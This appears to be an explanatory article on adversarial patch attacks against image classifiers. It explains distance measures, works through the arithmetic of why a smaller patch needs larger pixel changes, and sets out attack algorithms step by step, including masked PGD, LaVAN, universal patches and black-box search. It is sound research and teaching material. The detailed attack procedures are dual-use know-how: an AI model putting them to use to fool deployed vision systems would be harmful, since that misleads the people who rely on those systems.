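# Adversarial patches on image classifiers: why changing fewer pixels means changing them more

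## What is an adversarial patch, and what does an L0 budget limit?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has replaced, leaving the rest unchanged, so that an image classifier gives the wrong answer. Patches are a type of adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a machine-learning system fail. The best-known adversarial examples change nearly every pixel by an amount too small to see. A patch changes few pixels and usually changes them a lot, because an attacker who changes fewer pixels generally has to change them more to fool the classifier. A person can therefore see the patch plainly and still recognise the rest of the picture.

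### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. This interval is called the valid pixel range, and no real image contains a value outside it.

The network uses these numbers to compute a score, called a logit, for each class. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most patch research, has 1,000 classes, so an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 logits. The last step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a network with only three classes gives "banana" a logit of 5, "toaster" 3 and "snail" 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The class with the highest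 logit also has the highest probability and becomes the top label. Here, banana leads toaster, its nearest rival, by 2 logits. An attack has to overcome this lead, called the margin, to change the top label.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an image that is close to a valid original and that the network assigns to a wrong class chosen beforehand. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In the toy case, an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as either toaster or snail scores higher than banana, while an attack targeting snail must raise snail's score above both of the others. Targeted and untargeted success rates are therefore not interchangeable, even when the experiments otherwise match.

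Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly each logit responds to a small change in each colour value. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) assumes a black-box attacker who sees the score of every class; in a harder version, the attacker sees only the predicted label. White-box results are usually more informative about the relation between area and magnitude, because a failed black-box attack may only reflect a poor search.

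### Four measures of a change

"Close to the original" needs a measure of distance, and four are in common use. L0 counts the entries that differ between the two images. L1 adds up the absolute sizes of the differences. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. L-infinity is the largest single difference. Take a grey image of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and change it in four ways:

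| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05, −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| +0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| +0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| +0.80, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The three one-pixel changes all have an L0 of 1, although the largest is eighty times the smallest. An L0 budget of k pixels lets the attacker change at most k pixels but doesn't limit how much each one changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) defines L0 as measuring the number of altered pixels "but not the amount of perturbation". An L-infinity budget instead caps the size of every change and lets the attacker change every pixel.

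Under an L0 budget, only the valid pixel range, from 0 to 1, limits how far the attacker can change each chosen pixel. A pixel at 0.2 can rise by 0.8 or fall by 0.2, while a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5 in either direction. The largest possible change to a single colour value is therefore between 0.5 and 1, depending on its starting value.

Attackers tend to use this freedom fully. The Sparse-RS attack sets each colour value of each changed pixel to exactly 0 or 1, on the intuition that larger changes reach a wrong label sooner. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, observed the same tendency in two other L0 attacks and expected it to be strongest in targeted attacks. An attacker who wants changes that are both few and faint has to add a separate constraint. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019)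 limits the change to each component, because sparse attacks without such a limit are often clearly visible.

L1 measures both the size and number of changes, but it doesn't limit the peak. The first and third changes in the table both have an L1 of 0.20, yet one has a peak four times as high as the other. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested how much L1 attacks depend on such peaks by keeping the total budget and capping the change to each colour value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success, while the median peak fell by 80%. The attacks spread their changes over more colour values instead. An attacker who has used up an L0 budget can't do this, because they can't change any more pixels.

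### The patch as a formula

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, describe a patch with a mask. Let x be the original image, p the patch content, and m a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) * x + m * p

where * multiplies entry by entry. For the four-pixel image, let the mask be (0, 0, 1, 1) and let p hold the values 0 and 1 in its last two places. Then x′ is (0.2, 0.5, 0, 1). The change is (0, 0, −0.9, +0.6), with an L0 of 2 and an L-infinity of 0.9. The patch replaces what was underneath, and nothing in the formula asks p to resemble x.

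The formula also covers patches with impossible colours, which some experiments allow. Karmon and colleagues computed patches covering up to about 2% of the image in two versions, one with values confined to the range from 0 to 1 and one without any restriction. The unrestricted patches could not appear in an image file, and the paper compares them to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. On 100 images not used to compute the patches, the unrestricted patches made the classifier choose the attacker's label in 89% of cases, against 74.1% for the confined ones. They made it choose any wrong label in 100% of cases, against 78.9%. At this size, then, keeping to the valid range makes the attack considerably less successful.

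### Dense, sparse, patch

A dense perturbation may change every pixel, usually by a small amount. A sparse perturbation changes a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. A patch is a sparse perturbation whose pixels form one compact region. A plain L0 budget limits only the number of changed pixels, so the attacker chooses which pixels to change as well as their colours. Zuo and colleagues found that the chosen pixels were mostly scattered in small, isolated spots. With a patch, the attacker has to use whatever pixels the region contains, including those to which the classifier is not sensitive.

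Patches also differ in how many images and positions they must work on. An image-specific patch is made for one image and one position, and it can be very brittle. When Karmon and colleagues moved theirs by a single pixel, the network went back to the original label with high confidence. A universal patch must work on many images and in many positions. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Patch* that their universal, targeted patches need far more area than an untargeted attack on a single image. A patch size therefore means little unless the task is also stated.

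### A short history

Sparse attacks came before patches. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used a saliency map, which ranks pixels by how much changing them favours the target class over the others. On handwritten digits, they reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts and altered 4.02% of the input values on average. In their first demonstration, they raised each selected pixel by 1, the full width of the valid range. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face-recognition networks by changing only a printed pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of a face image. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) reported that changing one pixel, even a randomly picked one, could be enough, though some of the values lay outside the valid range. In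 *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Su, Vargas and Sakurai searched for such pixels systematically with a black-box method and changed the label of 16.04% of ImageNet test images on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Brown and colleagues then produced a printable sticker that makes classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. Soon afterwards, Karmon and colleagues showed that much smaller patches, kept away from the main object, could also work across images.

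### Counting pixels

Most ImageNet classifiers in this literature take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Such an image has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 colour values in total. The area fraction k/d is the number of changed pixels, k, divided by the total number of pixels, d.

| Region | Pixels | Colour values | Area fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 100 | 300 | 0.2% |
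| 25 by 25 | 625 | 1,875 | 1.2% |
| 50 by 50 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 5.0% |
| 84 by 84 | 7,056 | 21,168 | 14.1% |
| Whole image | 50,176 | 150,528 | 100% |

A 50 by 50 pixel square is still a common choice. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pastes ten published patches of that size across the ImageNet validation images, then repeats the test with the same patches shrunk to 25 by 25 and 10 by 10. Halving a square's side leaves a quarter of its area, so side lengths understate how quickly the attacker loses pixels. The share of the image that a patch covers also depends on the image's size. Karmon and colleagues used 42 by 42 patches for their single-image attacks on 299 by 299 images, covering 2.0% of each image. The same patch would cover 3.5% of a 224 by 224 image.

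Papers differ in what they count towards L0. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and a pixel is changed if any of its three colours is. The saliency-map attack counts each colour separately, so one fully altered pixel adds 3. Croce and colleagues attacked two standard ImageNet networks, VGG and ResNet, with a budget of 50 in each unit. With 50 pixels, which allows up to 150 changed colour values, the networks' error rates rose to 98.2% and 95.8%. With 50 colour values, they rose to 92.8% and 88.8%. Raw counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit. For a patch that changes all three colours of each pixel, the area fraction is the same in either unit, as long as k and d use the same one.

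### The trade-off stated precisely

The per-pixel magnitude, ε, is the largest change to any colour value of any pixel. An attack's success rate depends on k, ε, the classifier, the images and the attacker's goal. If the region shrinks from 84 by 84 pixels to 50 by 50, and the classifier, images and goal stay the same, by what factor must ε grow to keep the success rate at, say, 90%?

An L0 budget fixes k but lets ε grow to the edge of the valid range, so measuring how the two trade off requires experiments that vary both. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) does this for attacks on an ImageNet network, counting input dimensions rather than pixels. It finds that the success curves for different numbers of dimensions nearly coincide once the magnitude axis is rescaled. This suggests a regular trade-off between the number of dimensions and the size of the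 change, although those experiments do not confine the change to a compact square. For patches, the trade-off also has a limit, because no colour value can change by more than 1. If a smaller region would need a larger ε than that, the attack fails however long the attacker searches.

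## How is a patch computed?

Computing a patch is much like training a network, except that the optimiser keeps the weights fixed and adjusts pixels to produce an error, instead of adjusting the weights to reduce errors on a set of images. Most white-box patch attacks use some form of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack for dense perturbations, and restrict it to the pixels inside a mask.

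### Masked PGD

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) gives the algorithm line by line for an untargeted, image-specific patch. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) adds a magnitude limit, which is step 5 below.

1. Fill the region with random colours between 0 and 1, or start from the original pixels.
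2. Run the network on the patched image and compute a loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value and multiply it by the mask, which sets it to zero outside the region.
4. Move each colour value inside the region by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
5. If there is a magnitude limit ε, pull any value that has moved further than ε from its original back to a distance of exactly ε.
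6. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Go back to step 2, until the label changes or a set number of rounds is over.

The usual loss for an untargeted attack is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. In the earlier toy case, where banana has a probability of 86.7%, the loss is 0.14. If the attack brings banana down to 10%, the loss rises to 2.30. One round of the algorithm can be written as

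x′ ← Π(x′ + α · m * sign(∇L))

where x′ is the patched image, α the step size, m the mask and ∇L the gradient of the loss. Π stands for the two limits in steps 5 and 6.

The mask enforces the L0 budget by selecting the k pixels that the attack can change. Only step 5 applies the magnitude limit, ε. Setting ε to 1 has the same effect as skipping that step, because no valid change is larger than 1.

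Step 4 uses only the sign of each gradient because each value is limited separately. If the loss is roughly linear over a short distance, it rises most when every value moves by the full step, including values with small gradients.

The four-pixel image from before has values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. Suppose the mask covers the last two, the step is 0.1, ε is 0.3, and the loss keeps rising as the third value goes up and the fourth goes down. After one round the image is (0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 0.3). The third value stays at 1.0, the top of the valid range. The fourth reaches 0.1 after three rounds and stays there because of the magnitude limit ε. Without that limit, it would fall to 0 on the fourth round.

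Arvinte and colleagues measured how the limit ε affects the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Their randomly placed patches covered at most 6.25% of the image. The untargeted attack succeeded in 16% of cases with ε at 8/255, 26% at 16/255, 63% at 64/255 and 82% with no limit.

A stated ε is an upper bound on the change, and an attack may never reach it. *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, uses masked PGD to make an ImageNet network misclassify a photograph of a sports car. The attack alters a 20-by-120-pixel strip around the licence plate, or 4.8% of the image. The code sets ε to 0.8 but takes only ten steps of 0.01. If these are signed steps, no colour value moves by more than 0.1.

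Stopping an attack too early can also distort the result by making a network look robust. Rao and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with 8 by 8 patches in random positions. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 96.9% of the test images after only 10 rounds. Another network, which they had trained on images containing adversarial patches, had an error rate of 16.4% after 10 rounds and 18.1% after 100, which looks like a plateau, but the rate rose to 57.2% after 1,000 rounds. Restarting the attack from new random colours also raised the error rate, to 33.0% with 30 starts of 100 rounds each.

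Recent evaluations differ widely in how many gradient steps they use. *MRCert* (2026) uses up to 12,000 per image, from 80 random starts of 150 steps each, for square patches of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels on 224 by 224 images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses 100 steps per image and replaces the signed step with Adam, a common training optimiser that scales each step by a running record of past gradients.

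### The LaVAN algorithm

The attack of Karmon and colleagues is targeted, and its main difference from masked PGD lies in the loss. It maximises

M(target) − M(source)

where M is the logit of a class and the source is the class that the network originally chose. In the toy case with snail as the target, this difference starts at 1 − 5 = −4. The attack can raise it by pushing snail up, by pushing banana down, or both. Once the difference is positive, snail has overtaken banana, although toaster may still be ahead of both.

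Karmon and colleagues use logits because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' logits, and they report that the attack converges faster without it. The speedup may come from a stronger gradient at the start. In the toy example, snail starts with a probability of 1.6%. Raising its logit by 0.1 raises the logit difference by the full 0.1 but adds only about 0.16 percentage points to the probability, so an attack on the probability itself would begin with a very weak gradient.

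The attack was against a pretrained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The 42 by 42 pixel patch took up 2.0% of the 299 by 299 image and sat near a corner so that it would be unlikely to cover the main object. It started black. The attack stopped when the network gave the target class a probability of at least 90%, or after 10,000 rounds. The 90% threshold is stricter than requiring only a change of label, because a class with that probability must lead its nearest rival by at least 2.2 logits (the natural logarithm of 9).

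Anyone implementing the method should work from the formula rather than the printed pseudocode. The pseudocode subtracts the step that the formula adds. It also pushes down whichever class currently scores highest. Taken literally, that instruction makes the two gradients cancel as soon as the target class scores highest, possibly long before it reaches 90%.

Neither the confined nor the unrestricted version of the attack has a magnitude limit. In the confined version, which Karmon and colleagues call the image domain, the algorithm clips the patch to the valid range after every step. In the unrestricted version, the network domain, it skips the clipping, so the attack has a pure L0 budget, which fixes the set of pixels but lets their values change by any amount.

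### Patches for many images

A universal patch has to work on images that the attacker hasn't seen. Brown and colleagues therefore optimise an average. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image that results from transforming the patch p by t, for instance rotating or enlarging it, and pasting it onto image x at location l. With ŷ as the target class, they look for the patch

p̂ = arg max over p of E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

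where E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. The formula rewards a patch that makes the target likely across the whole range of conditions. In one of their white-box attacks, Brown and colleagues trained a single patch against five ImageNet networks at once.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from samples. In each round, Karmon and colleagues' universal version draws one of 100 training images and one location, then takes a step. It stops after 30 successful rounds in a row. The algorithm could instead average the gradient over a batch of images and then take one signed step for all of them, as *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) describes for dense perturbations.

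Averaging discards whatever helps on only one image. For example, the gradients of the target's score for one colour value of the patch might be +3, −2, +1 and −2 on four images, while those for a second colour value are +1 on all four. An attacker targeting only the first image gains three times as much from changing the first value as from changing the second. For a universal attacker, the first value's gradients average to zero, so only changing the second helps. Random positions and rotations remove still more, because a detail that must line up with a particular edge in the photograph won't line up with it again.

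Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, measured this loss for dense perturbations. They computed targeted perturbations that had to work on K images at once, added them to training images and labelled each image with its perturbation's target. The images themselves were unrelated to these labels, so a new network trained on this data could learn only from the perturbations. Perturbations that had to work on more images gave the network less to learn from. Its accuracy on ordinary test images from ten classes was 74.5% for K = 1, 57.4% for K = 8 and 19.1% for K = 256, compared with 10% for guessing.

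The universal perturbations were less fragile in return. When Park and colleagues shifted both kinds across the image, the image-specific ones dropped to chance level beyond eight pixels, while the universal ones kept some of their effect. These perturbations covered the whole image, so this is indirect evidence about patches, but it fits what Karmon and colleagues saw. Their image-specific patch failed on a second image unless they also copied over a wide border of the first image around it, so the patch evidently depended on its surroundings.

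Brown and colleagues also describe a camouflaged patch, for which they cap the L-infinity distance between the patch and a picture of the attacker's choice. Unlike the magnitude limit in masked PGD, this cap keeps the patch close to the chosen picture rather than to the scene underneath, so the change to the scene can still be as large as the valid range permits.

### Choosing the pixels as well

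The methods so far take the mask as given or draw it at random. An attacker can also optimise the mask, but gradients help less with this than with colours, because a colour value can change slightly while a pixel is either in the mask or out of it.

A single 50 by 50 patch has 30,625 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, which is a manageable number. After each colour update, Rao and colleagues try shifting the patch a few pixels up, down, left and right, and keep the shift that raises the loss most, if any does. This takes four extra runs of the network per round. Trying every set of scattered pixels is infeasible, because there are more than 10^600 ways to pick 224 pixels out of 50,176.

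*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* adapted PGD to this problem by taking a gradient step and then reducing the changes to the allowed number of pixels. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that this tends to get stuck on a poor set of pixels. Their method gives every pixel a continuous score, updates the scores by gradient, and puts the k highest-scoring pixels in the mask. Small changes in the scores often leave the top k unchanged, so the method draws new random scores whenever the mask has stayed the same for three rounds without success. For patches, it scores positions instead of pixels and places a square at each of the highest-scoring positions. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist dense perturbations, the older method with 20 pixels reduced accuracy to 25.2%, and Sparse-PGD reduced it to 9.0%.

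These methods let the selected pixels take any valid value. By contrast, *SAIF* (2022) separately limits the number of pixels changed (k) and the size of the change to each (ε), so an experimenter can vary one limit while holding the other fixed.

*Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin, 2024) instead starts with a dense perturbation and removes pixels from it in stages. To decide which pixels to keep, the method draws up to 1,000 random masks of the next, smaller size, applies the perturbation through each one, and records the loss. A pixel's score reflects the average loss over the masks that include it.

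Suppose four pixels remain and two have to go. The losses for the six possible pairs are:

| Pair kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 1.2 |
| A and D | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.5 |
| B and D | 0.2 |
| C and D | 0.6 |

A has an average loss of 0.97 over its three pairs, C 0.77, and B and D 0.53 each. The method keeps A and C, which is the best pair. But if B and D together had a loss of 1.3, A would still have the highest average, so the method would keep A and miss the best pair. Nemcovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring works best when pixels matter individually and not as a closely matched group.

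Two precautions make the assumption safer. First, the trimming is gradual, with 100 rounds of PGD before each cut to adjust the remaining pixels. In one illustrated run, the perturbation shrinks to 32,768 pixels, later to 8,192 and finally to 224. Second, during the PGD rounds the attack switches off pixels at random, in the same proportion that the next cut will remove, which discourages solutions that need every pixel. To produce patches, the method adds up the scores inside each possible small square, keeps the square with the highest total, sets its scores to zero and repeats. A budget of 224 pixels allows 56 squares of 2 by 2, or 14 of 4 by 4.

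### Searching without gradients

Sparse-RS, a black-box attack by Croce and colleagues, needs only the network's output scores. It uses random search, repeatedly proposing a change, querying the network, and keeping the change only if the loss falls. For untargeted attacks, the loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so a negative value means the network is wrong.

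The scattered-pixel version begins with k random pixels set to random extreme colours. Each proposal restores some of them to their original values and recolours the same number of new ones. The share of swapped pixels shrinks as the search goes on, much as a gradient method takes smaller steps near a solution. The patch version alternates between moving the square and repainting smaller squares inside it. Every proposal changes the right number of pixels, so the search doesn't need a projection step to meet the L0 budget.

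This crude procedure can outperform gradient-based attacks. With 50 scattered pixels on VGG, Sparse-RS reached the 98.2% error rate given earlier, while the PGD variant for scattered pixels reached 87.0%, even with full access to the network. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS needed a median of 25 queries per image. For patches, gradients did better. Using 20 by 20 squares, or 0.8% of the image, the white-box attack of Rao and colleagues succeeded on 98.3% of images on VGG, and Sparse-RS on 87.8%. This is probably because picking scattered pixels is mostly a discrete problem, which suits random search, while a square has few possible positions and many colour values, which suits gradients.

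Sparse-RS tests whether k pixels are enough to fool the network when each may change as much as possible, but it doesn't measure how small a change would be enough. Williams and Li (2023), in *CamoPatch*, point out that most patch attacks share this limitation. Their black-box attack fixes the size of the square and paints it with semi-transparent coloured circles. Once a patch fools the network, the attack accepts a repainted version only if it also fools the network and is closer to the original image in L2 distance. When it tries a new position, it sometimes accepts a worse result, mostly early in the search, to avoid getting stuck. Repainting reduces the total change, but a few colour values in the finished patch may still differ greatly from the original.

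## Why must a smaller region change more?

Each colour value that an attacker alters contributes to the change in the logits. Altering fewer pixels leaves fewer contributions, so each one has to be larger to overcome the same margin. For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the exact change required. Neural networks aren't linear, but the same algebra gives a first estimate for them.

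### The linear case

Let g be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one rival. In a linear classifier,

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the colour values, and the weights w and the constant b are fixed numbers. The margin M is the value of g for the unaltered image, and the attack succeeds once g falls to zero. The weights are also the gradient of g. A weight of 3 means that raising that colour value by 0.1 raises g by 0.3.

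Suppose the attacker can change only the colour values in a set S, each by at most ε. The best attack moves every one of them by the full ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each value then lowers g by ε times the absolute size of its weight, so the smallest sufficient magnitude is

ε = M / (sum of |w| over S)

Taking pixels out of S takes terms out of the sum, and ε has to rise to make up for them.

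Other measures of distance lead to a formula of the same kind. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove that the smallest change within S that closes the margin has an Lp size of M divided by the Lq size of the weights in S, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. (To compute an Lq size, raise each absolute value to the power q, add the results and take the qth root.) L-infinity therefore pairs with L1, and L2 with itself. With a margin of 2 and two colour values whose weights are 3 and −4, the formula gives:

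| Measure to minimise | Size of the weights | Smallest change | Changes to the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 | −0.29, +0.29 |
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | −0.24, +0.32 |
| L1 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0, +0.50 |

An attacker who minimises the largest change to either value changes both by the same amount, while one who minimises the total change (L1) changes only the more sensitive value.

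With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own margin and its own weights, and an untargeted attack can choose the class that needs the smallest ε. In the earlier toy case, banana leads toaster by 2 logits and snail by 4. If the weight differences inside a patch have an L1 size of 5 for banana–toaster and 16 for banana–snail, then toaster needs an ε of 0.4 and snail only 0.25, even though snail starts further behind. A targeted attack has to reach its assigned class even if another class needs a smaller ε.

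### From the whole image to 0.4% of it

As an illustration, a 224 by 224 image might have a margin of 2 and a gradient with an L1 size of 500, spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values. A region covering 5% of the image would then contain 5% of the gradient, or 25, so it would need an ε of 2/25 = 0.08.

| Area fraction | Gradient inside (L1) | Per-pixel magnitude | In steps of 1/255 | L2 size of change | L1 size of change |
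|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 0.004 | 1 | 1.6 | 602 |
| 5% | 25 | 0.08 | 20 | 6.9 | 602 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.4 | 102 | 15.5 | 602 |
| 0.4% | 2 | 1 | 255 | 24.5 | 602 |

If an attacker can change the whole image, moving each colour value by one step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file is enough to change the classification, and nobody would see it. If the attacker can change only 1% of the area, each colour value in that area has to move by two fifths of the range.

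Shrinking the region from d pixels to k multiplies the change needed per pixel by d/k. The L2 size of the perturbation grows only by the square root of d/k, because fewer pixels contribute to it. The L1 size stays the same, because the change per pixel grows by the same factor that the number of pixels shrinks.

The valid pixel range therefore means that a region below 0.4% of the image, about the size of a 14 by 14 square, can't close this margin. The real minimum is larger, because most values start somewhere inside the range and can't move its full width. If the attack is equally likely to need a rise or a fall, a value can move 0.5 on average, wherever it starts. The smallest workable area then doubles to 0.8%, or a 20 by 20 square.

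The limited range of pixel values also makes the required magnitude ε grow faster than d/k as the region shrinks toward the minimum area. If the colours in the region are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average change is ε − ε²/2, because some values reach the end of the range before they have moved by ε. The 1% region needs an average change of 0.4, so the attacker has to set ε to 0.55 rather than 0.4. For the 5% region, ε rises only from 0.080 to 0.084.

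Under these assumptions, the minimum area fraction equals the magnitude needed when every pixel changes, divided by the average room. Here that is 0.004/0.5 = 0.8%. For a classifier that withstands dense perturbations up to 8/255, it would be 6.3%, roughly a 56 by 56 square. A network that better resists dense perturbations should therefore require larger patches, as long as its gradient is spread just as evenly.

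### Random pixels, and pixels worth choosing

Real gradients are uneven, but if the attacker gets a random set of pixels, the unevenness averages out. Each colour value has a chance of k/d of being in S, so the sum of |w|^q over S is on average k/d times the sum over the whole image. Taking the qth root turns k/d into (k/d)^(1/q). An attack with an Lp limit of ε therefore succeeds roughly when

M ≤ ε · (k/d)^(1/q) · (Lq size of all the weights)

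The margin and the weights depend on the image and the classifier. The attacker's budget enters only through the product ε(k/d)^(1/q), which is the scaling law of Godfrey and colleagues. Two attacks with the same product should have the same success rate, even if one makes small changes over a large area and the other makes large changes over a small area. Under an L-infinity limit, q is 1 and the product is ε times k/d. Changing 10% of the values by up to 10/255 should then work as often as changing 5% by up to 20/255 or 1% by up to 100/255. Under an L2 limit, the product is ε times the square root of k/d.

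The formula replaces the gradient in S with its average over many random choices of S, which is a reliable approximation when S is large. If the sizes of the gradient entries vary by about as much as their mean, the total over a random 1% of the colour values typically differs from its expected value by less than 3%. The approximation is less reliable for a compact square, because all of its pixels may lie on the same patch of sky or the same dog's face.

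Under an L1 limit, area should still matter somewhat, although 1/q is zero and the formula makes area irrelevant. The best L1 attack on a linear classifier changes only the most sensitive colour value in the image, and a random subset usually doesn't include it. Godfrey and colleagues estimate how much sensitivity is lost by assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution. By that estimate, the largest weight among 1% of an ImageNet image's colour values would be about three quarters of the largest overall, so the L1 budget would have to grow by only a third. On handwritten digits, this correction worked fairly well for the smallest subsets but was too large for bigger ones.

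An attacker who can choose the region should need a smaller change than the average region requires. If 1% of the image holds 4% of the gradient's L1 size, four times its proportional share, the required change in the worked example falls to a quarter, from 0.4 to 2/20 = 0.1.

Few regions can hold much more than an equal share of the gradient. If an image is divided into 100 equal regions, at most 25 of them can hold 4% of the gradient each. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove a similar limit for L2 in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each capture a share α of the gradient's length. This limit also applies to patches, because changes to separate regions are perpendicular to each other. On average, a region covering 1% of the image captures a tenth of the length. At most 25 such regions can capture a fifth, which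 would halve the L2 change they need.

### Earlier forms of the argument

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changes too faint to see can fool a classifier when they are spread across the whole image. If a linear classifier has n inputs with weights of average size m, then changing every input by ε in the right direction moves the output by εmn. The effect grows with n, while the change to each input stays tiny. In the worked example, mn is 500, so a change of 0.004 to every input moves the output g by 2. If the attacker makes the same change to only 1% of the inputs, g moves by 0.02.

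The direction of each change matters as much as the number of changes. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 0.004 would typically move g by only about 0.005, because most of the changes cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used changes that all pushed the output in the same direction. They tested these on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. They argued that neural networks share this weakness because designers favour nearly linear components, which make the networks easier to train.

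Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to deep networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To a first approximation, a perturbation of Lp size ε can raise a network's loss by ε times the Lq size of the loss gradient. A network with d inputs usually starts training with weights proportional to 1/√d, so the effect of a fixed per-pixel change grows with √d rather than d. They proved this for untrained networks and found in experiments that the pattern persists after ordinary training.

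This correction applies when the size of the whole image varies, not when a patch covers part of an image. A 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image has one forty-ninth of the pixels, and the network's weights stay the same, so the linear estimate is that each pixel must change 49 times as much as in an attack on the whole image. A separate network for 32 by 32 images has larger individual weights, so fooling it would take only about 7 times the change per pixel. Because these factors differ under an L-infinity limit, robustness measured on whole small images is a poor guide to small patches on large ones. The difference conflicts with a suggestion by Godfrey and colleagues that attacking a few dimensions of a large input is effectively equivalent to attacking a small input, although the formulas for the two cases look alike.

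*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) quantifies this trade-off for L2. An unrestricted attacker must change an image by at least its L2 distance to the decision boundary, where two classes tie. An attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space needs about √(d/m) times that change, because the subspace captures on average m/d of the gradient's squared length. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs ten times the L2 change. With a single random direction on an ImageNet-sized input, the attacker needs about 400 times.

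This tenfold increase is consistent with the hundredfold increase in the worked example. If the L2 size grows tenfold while only a hundredth of the values can change, each of those values changes a hundred times as much. A more serious difference is that the random subspaces of Fawzi and colleagues are not sets of pixels, since a typical direction in one of them alters every pixel a little. The averaging argument above extends the square-root law to random pixels, but neither result covers a compact square.

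*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) bounds the success rate of attacks confined to any kind of subspace, using two quantities. The first is the estimated distance to the boundary, which is the lead in logits divided by the L2 length of the gradient. The second is α, the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace. For a random subspace of k dimensions, α is about √(k/d), which gives the square-root law again. If the subspace is perpendicular to the gradient, α is zero, and moving within it brings the image no closer to the boundary. The same is true of changes to a patch of pixels to which the classifier doesn't respond.

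At the opposite extreme, a small subspace can capture a large share of the gradients of many images at once. Dohmatob and colleagues show how to build one from the directions those gradients have in common, and use it to explain why a single dense perturbation can work on many images. However, these shared directions need not be confined to a small region. An attack that uses just one dimension can still alter the entire image, because the number of dimensions and the number of pixels are separate constraints.

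Other explanations rely on geometry instead of gradients. In a space with very many dimensions, most points in a large region can lie close to its edge, so almost any image might be near a decision boundary, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked the assumptions behind this idea by scaling the same photographs to different resolutions. Attacks became easier as the number of pixels rose. But the images of each class also occupied an ever smaller part of the available space, whereas most of these theories assume that a class is spread out. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

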